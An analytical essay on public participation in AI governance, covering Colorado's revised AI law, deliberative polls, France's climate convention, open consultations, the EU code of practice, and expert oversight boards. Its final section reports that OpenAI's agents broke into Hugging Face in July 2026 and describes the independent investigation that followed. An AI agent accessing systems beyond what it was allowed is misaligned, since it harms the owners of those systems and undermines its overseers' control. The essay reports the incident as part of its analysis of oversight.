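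So the poll was well timed, since the law was certain to come up again within months. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that build or use predictive systems. (The same lab has run a forum on AI agents in collaboration with AI companies, which the Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* describes.)

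The Colorado sample is too small for precise estimates. For a simple random sample of size n, the 95% margin of error on a percentage near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). That is about 7 points either way for the 202 participants nationally, which is tolerable, but nearly 14 points for the 52 in Colorado. Comparisons with the control group are less precise because both groups contribute error, so the margin on the difference is about 9 points nationally and 18 points in Colorado. Asking the same people twice helps somewhat, because stable differences between individuals cancel out. But if 60% of the Colorado participants backed a rule after deliberating and 50% of the control group did, a legislator could conclude very little about Coloradans from that gap alone.

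The working group was a stakeholder forum, whose members The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes as business, education and consumer-rights advocates. It met in private, according to the law firm Clark Hill. On 17 March 2026, Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a plan. The legislature then adopted the group's proposal nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

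For the companies involved, the new law is lighter in several ways. It drops the duty of reasonable care, and it no longer makes them assess the impact of their systems or run a risk-management programme. What remains is mainly a set of rights for individuals, which the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) sets out:

- An organisation must tell people before it uses an automated system to help make an important decision about them.
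- If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the system's part in it.
- That person may correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained human with the authority to overrule the system.
- Only the state attorney general can enforce these rules, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Individuals can't sue under the law.

Lawyers disagree about how much protection Coloradans lost. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that the new law falls well short of gutting the old one. It covers more of finance and healthcare, and it stops developers and their customers from using contracts to shift liability for discrimination onto each other. Companies may therefore keep doing much of the risk management the law no longer requires, to protect themselves in court. That is plausible for a big bank with a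 legal department, but seems less likely for a small landlord who buys tenant-screening software.

The poll's participants discussed consumer rights, and the new law contains many of these rights, but that doesn't show that the poll affected the law. The sponsor, Rodriguez, wanted those rights anyway. When the working group finished in March, he told Birkeland (2026), a reporter at the state capitol, that his "core values" were access to the decision and an opportunity to correct it. The working group wrote the text, and it had no obligation to consider what the poll's 254 participants had told Stanford.

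Unlike the poll's participants, the working group could sink the bill, as the technology industry had shown in August. A deal that satisfied both the industry and the consumer groups could pass, but losing either would probably have meant another year of fighting. Saunders and Furman (2026), who lead Colorado's technology association and its chamber of commerce, defend the process in *From pause to progress* as exactly what they had asked for, a pause and more voices at the table. They have a point, given that two years of ordinary legislative bargaining had failed. However, everyone at the table represented an organisation, and nobody was there simply as a person whom an algorithm might turn down for a flat.

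The federal government was also putting pressure on Colorado. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, mentions a December 2025 executive order that criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and a federal lawsuit against the Colorado law. The order may well have made the consumer groups more willing to settle. The lawsuit can't explain the working group's proposal, because the AI company xAI sued in April 2026, a month after the group had finished. Mills gives that date in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) and adds that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, with enforcement suspended in the meantime. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could delay it.

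Opinion surveys in Colorado do not settle whether the state weakened its AI law against the will of its people. KUNC's *Majority of Coloradans dislike AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,400 registered voters in which two thirds had an unfavourable opinion of AI, including 81% of those aged 18 to 44. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) found that voters in one of the state's congressional districts favoured federal AI regulation. But someone can dislike AI without having a view on whether a bank should file impact assessments. A Deliberative Poll is designed to find out what people think about such questions once they understand the choice. Colorado held one, but it had no official route into the negotiations.

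### France: what happens when the president promises to act

The American exercises arguably never had a fair chance, because no government had promised them anything. France is the best test of that argument. After the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron convened a Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

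Macron promised that the convention's proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or directly into regulations. Few governments have promised a mini-public so much. Legal experts helped the members write many of the proposals in a form close to legislation, so officials could not dismiss them as too vague to use.

The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 within days and rejected the other three: a 110 km/h speed limit on motorways, a 4% tax on dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Counting only this initial response, uptake was 98%.

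Many of the proposals were then weakened as they went through ministries, lobbying and parliament. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. When the ban took effect, it covered three routes from Paris-Orly airport, which Air France had already given up as a condition of its pandemic rescue. The convention also wanted a referendum on adding climate protection to Article 1 of the constitution. Macron agreed to hold one, but dropped it when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

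The flight ban shows why counts of adopted proposals differ so much. One person could count it as adopted because France did ban some short flights, and another as partly adopted because the threshold changed. Someone looking only at the convention's effect on actual flights could fairly count it as nothing. The same choice arises for each of the 149 proposals, so the totals will differ widely even if everyone counts honestly. In spring 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the proposals unaltered. Ministers reached a far higher figure by also counting partial adoption and measures in other laws and the budget. Counting also gives every proposal equal weight, although one rule on building insulation may save more carbon than a dozen other proposals combined.

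The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals. They were hardly neutral, having spent months on the text. Still, the second meeting was a good idea that other organisers could copy cheaply, because it put the people who knew the proposals best in front of journalists just before parliament considered the bill.

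The convention influenced French law, probably more than any earlier national citizens' assembly in the country, but much less than Macron's promise implied. His promise helped to get 146 proposals onto the government's agenda, but it couldn't commit legislators who had not agreed to it. An assembly on frontier AI would face a similar problem. A minister could promise to adopt its advice on when developers should pause training, but the decision might lie with a legislature, a court or a company.

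### New assemblies on AI

American interest in assemblies on AI has grown since Zhang's trial. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California, a state government programme for public deliberation. He presents them as ways to channel public input into policy but doesn't name a decision that any of them has changed, perhaps because they are too new to have changed one.

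Rose, who used to work on public engagement at Meta, is confident that such programmes lead to better policy and more trust. His main example is Taiwan, where Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credited new participation tools and a change in political culture with raising public trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Tang ran much of that programme. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and was unusually successful in the first year of the pandemic, 2020, and either could have greatly affected trust. Participation may have helped, but the figures can't show how much.

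Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) argue in *Participatory AI* that public involvement needs a clear target, such as a specific model, standard, regulation or deployment that the public's input could change. A panel on "the future of AI" has no such target. They point to the permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris, which can propose legislation to the city council and monitor its policies, and which could take up the city's own use of AI. Unlike a temporary panel, a permanent assembly doesn't depend on a politician's wish to hold one, and it can raise a matter again the next year if officials ignore its advice.

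### Open consultations

Governments mostly consult the public on AI by publishing a document and inviting comments, which is much cheaper than holding a citizens' assembly. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three of these consultations in *Lost in Translation*. The United States asked about "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI in general, and Colombia about a national roadmap for adopting AI ethically.

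| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Per million inhabitants (rough) | 1 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of those published | Academia, 57.5% |
| Evidence of use | A report that said the agency had sought comment, but not how the comments influenced it | An interim response that linked concerns to measures | A statement that comments had "improved" the roadmap |

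Self-selection is a bigger problem than the small number of responses. The 40 members of Zhang's assembly were probably a better guide to American opinion than the 326 people who wrote to the government, because the organisers recruited them. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the American respondents were largely people with a stake in the argument over open and closed models. The high proportion of individuals doesn't show otherwise, since a software developer who builds on open models also counts as an individual, and the anonymous respondents strongly favoured open systems.

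The design of the consultations discouraged everyone else. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and didn't link to it from the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days after the deadline, which was enough time to read the 73 submissions but not to rethink a national strategy in response. When Aaronson and Moreno asked what it had done with the comments, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed them and incorporated the relevant ones, but the two researchers found the structure and content of the draft unchanged.

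Australia did much better. Officials held a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables, and five months after the deadline they published an account of what they had heard and what they would do. Their plans included a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, which they presented as a response to submissions asking for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless rate none of the three governments as "responsive", because none really took the comments and changed its policies. This seems a bit harsh on Australia. An advisory group that operated for less than a year is a modest result, but the government did link an action to the comments it received, which the other two did not. Its account doesn't show whether it would have set up the group anyway.

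Several of the paper's eight recommendations would bring in more people, through wider publicity, better background materials and regular online town halls. These would make participants more representative but would not do much to get their views adopted. Britain's debate on GM crops drew more than 36,000 questionnaires and had a minor influence on policy. Only the recommendation that officials show how they responded to comments might make adoption more likely. Aaronson and Moreno report that across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, and these three cases suggest that the rest are realistic.

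### The EU's code of practice

The European Union ran a consultation on the most capable models and put much more effort into it than most consultations receive. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet them. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere signed up to comment. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and delivered the final code in July 2025.

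This let outsiders debate a draft while it could still change, which few of the exercises above did. Ordinary citizens played little part. The drafting process was a very large stakeholder forum, and commenting usefully on a draft about model evaluations takes expertise and a lot of spare time.

Developers of general-purpose models also had more access than other stakeholders, with their own workshops with the chairs in addition to the meetings and written comments that were open to everyone. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. The Commission explained that the code was addressed mainly to developers, and it promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants. The AI Act partly supports the Commission's position, since it allows the AI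 Office to invite developers to take part in drawing up codes, whereas campaign groups, academics and others "may support the process".

Both sides have a reasonable case. The people who run the safety tests know which requirements are workable, and a voluntary code protects nobody if no developer signs it. But the developers' power also came from the need for their signatures, much as the technology industry's power in Colorado came from its ability to block a deal. Developers that objected to the final text could refuse to sign, as Meta did, while campaign groups could only publish criticism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

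One change between drafts shows how hard it is to trace influence. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks, the severe and widespread harms that developers of the most capable models must assess. Under the final code, every signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Developers had an obvious interest in a shorter list, but someone with no commercial interest could also have argued that discrimination depends mostly on how a particular bank or employer uses a model, and that other laws deal with it better. Participants who have the drafts and workshop minutes can at least look for when the text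 changed and ask who requested it, whereas nobody outside the Colorado working group can do the same for that group's work.

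## How do participants' orientations shape their engagement?

Colorado's working group and Stanford's Deliberative Poll considered the same AI law in the same month, but their participants came for different reasons. The business and consumer advocates in the working group had to satisfy their members and backers, whereas the poll's participants did not have to answer to anyone. These differences are part of a participant's orientation, which is what a person brings to the process before discussion starts.

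An orientation has at least five parts, which can conflict with one another. A nurse picked by lottery for a panel on AI in hospitals would bring all five. Her stake is what she could gain or lose; for example, software might take over part of her job. Her worldview is her general idea of a good society, perhaps one in which governments interfere less. Her view of politics includes whether she thinks officials ever listen. Her attitude to the technology may be mixed if, for instance, she uses a chatbot to write letters but doesn't want one near her patients. Her role is the capacity in which she speaks, which could be nurse, patient, taxpayer or citizen.

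### Stake

People with a stake in a decision usually know more about it than others, but they also have more to lose by conceding a point, so organisers often exclude them. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual worry that partisans come to persuade others and can't change their own minds without letting down whoever sent them.

Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold (2007), in *Turning up the Heat*, used German cases to compare forums of partisans, such as stakeholders, with forums of lay citizens. The lay forums did well at deliberation but could fall short on influence and on legitimacy with outsiders. The partisan forums also had substantial problems with both legitimacy and influence, even though their members can deliver support for a policy or organise against it. The comparison therefore favours lay forums on deliberation but does not clearly favour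 either type on influence.

In Colorado, the stakeholders' influence came largely from the technology industry's ability to block the bill. A stakeholder forum without that kind of power may have no more influence than a citizens' jury.

Partisans who are kept off a panel are still part of the politics around it. Hendriks (2002) studied a citizens' jury in New South Wales on a proposed deposit scheme for drinks containers. She argues that such forums challenge interest groups by bringing in new players and giving the groups an unfamiliar role, and that some groups respond by staying away, which harms the process. A trade association with good access to ministers, for example, gains little by making its case to a panel of strangers. Hendriks suggests incentives and small design changes to address this. The problem would be severe for a panel on frontier AI, because the developers hold most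 of the test results and could decline to appear.

The partisans' weaker deliberation probably reflects their mandate more than their character. Bächtiger and Beste (2017), in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, argue that politicians and ordinary citizens can both deliberate well in suitable institutions. There is very little evidence on this for AI beyond Colorado.

### Worldview

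According to Yale law professor Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, people judge facts in ways that fit their idea of how society should work. Researchers place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to collectivist. For example, a hierarchical individualist favours free markets and advancement on merit, while an egalitarian collectivist wants institutions that reduce inequality. If the theory is right and the effect is strong, deliberation has a serious problem, because these two people could interpret the same expert's testimony differently.

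In *Participatory Policymaking Across Cultural Cognitive Divides*, Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues tested how serious the problem is. The team included Kahan, the theory's main advocate, as well as scholars of deliberation. They first examined how organisers frame issues. The National Issues Forums, an American discussion programme, publishes guides that offer three or four approaches to each issue. Four trained coders placed 154 of these approaches, from guides published between 1989 and 2009, on the two scales. The team then compared the results with a 2004 survey of 1,840 American adults.

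| | Share of the public | Share of the approaches on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian individualist | 53% | 24% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 24% | 14% |
| Egalitarian collectivist | 18% | 27% |
| Hierarchical collectivist | 5% | 36% |

The guides split evenly between hierarchical and egalitarian approaches, the division that causes most of the conflict in American politics, but they leaned heavily towards collectivist approaches. The mismatch with the public is less firm than it looks in the table, because most people scored near the middle and small changes in the survey's wording could move them into another row. In the coders' data, hierarchical approaches were also three times as likely as egalitarian ones to come first in a guide, a pattern nobody had been looking for. Probably no one intended this, but a determinedly non-partisan organisation produced it for twenty years, which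 is a reason to have outsiders check a briefing even when the organisers mean well.

The team's other study looked at whether people get past their worldviews when they deliberate. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together a stratified random sample of voters to study a ballot measure, and the state mails their one-page statement to every registered voter. In 2010 two panels of 24 met for five days each. One considered mandatory minimum prison sentences, which nearly three quarters of Oregon voters supported. A typical group of 24 voters would have included about 18 supporters, but after five days the panel had three, a difference that chance can hardly explain. The 21 opponents held worldviews from across the cultural range.

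The other panel considered medical marijuana dispensaries and backed them by 13 to 11. Almost all the support came from egalitarians. The measure later won 44% of the statewide vote, equivalent to 10 or 11 of 24 panelists, so the panel's final vote gives little sign that deliberation moved people in either direction.

The two panels had much the same design and, if anything, the marijuana panel deliberated slightly better. Gastil and colleagues suspect that the arguments made the difference, because the sentencing measure's backers presented a poor case. That seems plausible. People can agree across cultural lines when the evidence or advocacy strongly favours one side, but otherwise they tend to divide as the public does. There are two cautions. The researchers measured worldviews in a survey a year later, which only 36 of the 48 panellists completed, and estimated the rest statistically.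 Oregon's voters also disagreed with both panels, passing the sentencing measure with 57% of the vote and rejecting the dispensaries.

The best evidence about worldviews and AI comes from surveys. Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* (2023), surveyed 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI and found that individualism and egalitarianism helped to explain their attitudes, along with general caution about risk and scepticism about technology. People who saw more benefit in AI were more willing to see it used, but that didn't carry over to their views on governing it. The survey shows that worldviews matter before anyone deliberates. Whether they still matter afterwards is mostly unknown, because the Deliberative Polls on AI have compared Democrats with Republicans, and party is only a rough stand-in for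 worldview.

### View of politics

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most people don't want a larger part in politics. They concluded from a national survey and focus groups that Americans dislike political argument and see it as a sign that politicians are self-interested. In their view, people would like competent, disinterested officials to govern out of sight, as long as the public could step in if necessary. People call for more participation, on this account, because they distrust politicians, not because they want to take part. If so, a citizens' assembly would be a chore for them and would expose them to more of the argument they dislike.

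Michael Neblo and colleagues disputed this in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010). They argued that people can be sick of politics as it is without rejecting politics altogether. They asked Americans whether they would join a deliberative session, and sent real invitations to online discussions with members of Congress. Willingness was widespread, and higher among younger people, ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes, who usually take less part in politics. The team also reversed some of the survey questions from *Stealth Democracy*. Many people who thought politicians should stop talking and act also thought they should debate things thoroughly before acting, so agreement with the original questions doesn't mean that people reject debate.

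Neblo and colleagues have the stronger case, mainly because they offered people a real chance to take part. But the offer was unusually attractive, since it was for a short session from home with a politician who has power. The same people might not give up several weekends for a panel whose report nobody has promised to read.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on what people think they are being offered. For *Picturing deliberation*, van der Does and Petit held eleven focus groups in Brussels in 2019 and 2020 with 54 people who were unhappy with politics. The participants were activists from the Yellow Vests and Youth for Climate, residents of a poor neighbourhood, homeless people, and cleaners and technicians at the European Parliament. The researchers showed each group six pictures of ways to tackle social problems, including a voting booth, a protest, a soup kitchen and people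 talking around tables.

Participants who thought the picture of the tables showed an informal chat liked it. One unemployed man described people eating together and talking about everything. Those who thought it showed an official discussion within "the system" were much more negative. The researchers chose the groups for variety, so the study can't show how common either reaction is. But the difference could explain why disaffected people can sound keen on deliberation in a survey and then stay away from the event, as several studies cited by van der Does and Petit have found.

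Organisers face a trade-off because timed speaking turns and a trained facilitator protect quiet participants but also make a discussion look official. An AI company that hosts its own panel has a further difficulty, since people who suspect that consultations serve the powerful will find that easier to believe when the company is paying for the panel. Some people are also reluctant to join a deliberation run by AI software. There is hardly any direct evidence on how politically disaffected people respond to invitations about AI in particular.

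### Role

A person's answer can depend on the role in which they give it. For example, someone may want an AI agent to stop and ask for permission only rarely when they are its user, but often when they are a patient whose records another person's agent might open.

*Changing hats* (Hughes and Pollard, 2014) reviews evidence on whether people deliberate as consumers or as citizens. Some of it suggests that they shift from consumer to citizen. In Texas, the share of Deliberative Poll participants willing to pay more for electricity to support wind power rose by about 30%. In a British poll, more people agreed after deliberating that voters should put the public's interests before those of their own family. However, participants may also have wanted to avoid looking selfish in front of strangers. The review also covers experiments showing that people cooperate more after talking, but these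 don't settle whether people become more generous or just go along with the group.

In the 2008 US National Citizens' Technology Forum, organisers and participants disagreed about the participants' role. CNS-ASU, an Arizona State University centre that studies nanotechnology's place in society, ran the forum with partners at North Carolina State University. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related sciences to improve people's abilities. Seventy-four people in six cities completed the forum. The organisers paid each of them $500 to read a 61-page briefing, meet in person on two weekends and join nine two-hour online sessions in between. The organisers wanted ordinary people with no advocacy or business connection to the technology, and the materials implied that participants should have no strong opinions about it either.

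*Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) uses transcripts to show that participants and moderators disagreed about which topics were relevant. While choosing questions for the experts, participants made more than 40 comments about the environment, health and safety. One asked how factory workers might be exposed to tiny particles, and another asked where the waste would go. The moderators repeatedly ruled these topics too broad or irrelevant to human enhancement, and one said that products such as stain-resistant trousers were outside the discussion. Participants answered that hundreds of nanotechnology products were already on sale and that people could learn from them.

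A participant in Arizona, speaking as a member of a Native American nation, asked how her people could refuse nanotechnology in their hospitals and what would happen to their traditional medicines if the land became polluted. A participant in Wisconsin took up her point and tried to add the environment to the group's list of questions. The moderator again doubted that it was relevant and later told the group to cut the list to five, and the woman from Arizona said she was giving up.

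The organisers alone had set the scope, and they treated participants as neutral judges of a distant future. The moderators had reasons to keep to that scope, since a forum that discusses everything produces a vague report and most of the enhancement technologies didn't exist yet. But many participants preferred to speak as workers, residents or members of a community that would have to live with the results. Similarly, a panel that an AI company asks about a chatbot's tone could also want to discuss electricity use or jobs.

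Participants' roles also affect what they keep to themselves. One participant in Madison, Wisconsin, had reported on the subject as a journalist but tried to take part simply as a citizen. He held back what he knew to avoid seeming like a know-it-all, and found this frustrating. Others in Madison saw themselves mainly as research subjects, and one joked about the Milgram experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving people electric shocks. Of the 13 participants whose interviews the researchers could code, only one was confident that the group's report would have an impact.

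The interviews cover a single site, where participants were better educated and richer than those elsewhere. Interviewees praised the in-person sessions that the interviewers had helped to run and criticised the online ones that the national organisers had run. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect bias. The online transcripts, however, come from all six sites and don't depend on the interviews.

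### Attitude to the technology

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public. But more than half of each group worried that government regulation would be too lax rather than too strict.

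Pew did the fieldwork in 2024, which is a long time ago in this field, so the size of the gap may have changed. Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on it, and many earn a living from it. The gap combines the effects of these differences, so one can't assume that the public would come to share experts' views if it knew more.

The National Citizens' Technology Forum gives some evidence against that assumption. According to NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, 82% of participants were at least somewhat certain beforehand that the benefits of enhancement technologies outweighed the risks, and 66% were afterwards. The reading and discussion seem to have made participants warier without turning most of them against the technologies.

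Participants who know less about a subject seem to change their opinions more, according to studies cited by the political scientist Marina Lindell. Hughes and Pollard find that people with settled views tend to interpret new evidence to fit those views. In a 2000 Danish Deliberative Poll on joining the euro, for example, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition rose from 37% to 43%. Both sides gained because the share of undecided participants fell from 18% to 1%.

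Much of frontier AI is unfamiliar to the public. Plenty of people have a view on chatbots in schools, but few will have one on how dangerous a model's biological knowledge must be before extra safeguards apply. Panel members' opinions on that question could change considerably in a weekend, so the organisers should repeat the exercise with a different briefing and experts before they rely on the result.

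### How strong feelings fill a room

Attitudes also affect who turns up. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, 30% oppose a technology, 50% are unsure and 20% favour it. Opponents feel strongly, so 2% of them attend an open council meeting, compared with 0.5% of supporters and 0.2% of the unsure. Opponents then make up 600 of the 800 people there, or 75%.

| | People in the city | Attendance rate | People in the room | Share of the room |
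|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 30,000 | 2% | 600 | 75% |
| Unsure | 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 12.5% |
| Favour | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 12.5% |

Opponents make up 30% of the city but 75% of the 800 people at the meeting, although nobody has lied or packed it. The city's largest group is almost absent. Britain's debate on GM crops had much the same pattern. A group's share of the room is its share of the population multiplied by its attendance rate, divided by the sum of those products for all groups. Better publicity therefore won't correct the imbalance if it raises every group's attendance rate by the same proportion. Doubling all three rates would bring in 1,600 people, and 75% of them would still be opponents.

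An analyst who knows the city's true proportions can correct questionnaire results for the excess of opponents by counting each opponent as 0.4 of a person, each supporter as 1.6 and each unsure person as 4. Reweighting afterwards can't correct a conversation, because the 100 unsure people will already have listened to 600 opponents.

In practice, organisers run into this problem even without a heated controversy. In 2018 and 2019 a German science-communication body held public events on genome editing, the precise alteration of DNA, and recruited through flyers in libraries, schools and event venues. Breuer and Penkler (2024), in *Between Open Deliberation and the Capturing of Public Opinion*, studied three of these events, each with 40 to 80 participants. Participants included biology teachers and students, and people with cancer or hereditary diseases. The organisers had hoped for a representative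 group and admitted that they hadn't got one. Yet in some documents they promised to pass the participants' opinions on to politicians as a public assessment of the technology. The events worked well for letting interested people think aloud, but they couldn't also provide that assessment.

### What a designer can and can't change

Recruitment is the easiest thing to improve. In the invented city, quotas based on attitudes would reserve 30 seats in every 100 for opponents, 50 for the unsure and 20 for supporters. This would fix the proportions, but it wouldn't make the unsure people who accept typical of those who decline, because someone who gives up a weekend for a subject is probably more interested in it than their neighbours. According to Participedia, the American technology forum recruited through newspaper and online advertisements, followed by a screening questionnaire. Powell and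 colleagues found in their 2010 article that participants were better educated, richer and more liberal than the public, although the organisers had called them roughly representative.

Pay helps with this because it gives people a reason to come that is unrelated to the subject. Suppose a fee raises attendance in the invented city by one percentage point in every group. Attendance is now 900 opponents, 600 unsure people and 300 supporters, so the opponents' share falls from 75% to 50%. The equal increase across groups is an assumption, and the same fee will matter more to a student than to a surgeon. Oregon paid its panellists the state's average wage and covered their expenses, which seems a sensible standard for several days' work.

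Organisers partly control framing. Besides having both sides check the briefing, they can rotate the order of the options between groups. The 2008 forum suggests also letting participants add questions before the organisers fix the agenda. Organisers could also say what is out of scope and why, so that people can decline to take part if the issue they care about is excluded.

The way the group starts work seems to matter too. *How Deliberation Happens* analyses 19 forums using an index of how well participants' policy preferences line up with their underlying reasons. Scores rose in the vast majority of forums, and rose most where organisers first built the group and its norms for discussion. This helped especially on complex subjects, where a planned direct impact on policy could make reasoning worse if the group had not had that preparation. The finding is a stronger argument for giving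 a citizens' panel on AI a day to settle in than for taking away its power.

Organisers can also combine a stakeholder forum with a lay panel. Stakeholders can say which rules they could accept, and the panel, whose members have no clients to represent, can then judge those rules. Running the two separately keeps lobbyists from dominating a discussion among newcomers. The organisers still have to decide in advance what happens if the two groups disagree, because otherwise the decision-maker will pick the answer it prefers.

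Even a well-designed process leaves some interests, doubts and disagreements unchanged. A company with a lot to lose can still refuse to give evidence or lobby against the result. A participant who thinks that nobody will act on the report may be right, and better facilitation won't change that. People who disagree about values may still disagree after five well-run days, as Oregon's marijuana panel did when it split 13–11. When that happens, organisers do better to publish the vote and each side's reasons than to press for a consensus that only the people in the room would recognise.

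## When does outside expert scrutiny of AI companies work?

Oregon's panellists could read every word of the ballot measures they judged. Outside experts who want to judge a frontier AI system need test results, training records and conversations with staff, and only the developer can provide those. How much the experts achieve seems to depend on four conditions:

- Access: whether they can see the evidence that bears on their question, including evidence the company would not have picked out for them.
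- Independence: who appoints them, who pays them and who can get rid of them.
- Freedom to publish: whether they can report an unwelcome finding, or at least report that the company has removed something.
- A duty to respond: whether the decision-maker owes their advice a public answer.

Most arrangements do well on one or two of these and badly on the rest. For example, a company's own safety researcher has excellent access but very little freedom to publish, while a university critic usually has great freedom to publish but very little access.

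### Drug regulation as a benchmark

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, has consulted outside experts for decades. For a difficult application, it can convene an advisory committee of mostly doctors and scientists, often with a consumer representative. The members read the trial data, question the company and the FDA's own reviewers in public, and usually vote, though the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. The FDA chooses the members and checks them for financial conflicts. The company can't hold back its data, because it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug.

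Daval and colleagues (2023), writing in JAMA Health Forum, found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of its advisory committees' votes on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees favoured, but turned down only 67% of those they opposed. An earlier study by Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross in the Milbank Quarterly (2019), covering 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time, mostly by being stricter. The studies may differ on whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its committees because they cover different periods and decisions, and because a drug that the FDA first refuses can win approval years later.

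These percentages don't measure influence, because the committee and the agency study the same trials and would often have agreed anyway. The most informative cases are those where a committee votes against a drug. The FDA eventually approved the drug in about a third of them. The best-known example is aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, none of the 11 voting members accepted the company's favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it seven months later, and three members resigned. The data and the committee's objections were still on the public record for doctors and insurers to read.

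### Boards that companies set up for themselves

Technology companies have also created expert boards without a regulator's backing. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. Even with better appointments, the council would not have had much to do, because Google planned four meetings that year and gave it no power over any product.

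Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that influenced its decisions. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against even a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Axon had also faced fierce outside criticism, so the resignations may not have been the only reason for the pause.

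Axon's AI ethics board had decent access and saw the drone plan early, but the company did not have to respond to the board's vote before acting. The only sanction left to members was resignation, which each could use only once.

### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an unusually frank account of what they could and couldn't do.

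The outside experts took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they value at about $400,000. They expected to spend two days on the premises but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data that they had described in drafts of their report. Freedom to publish can improve access in this way, because a company that knows a report will list missing evidence has a reason to supply it.

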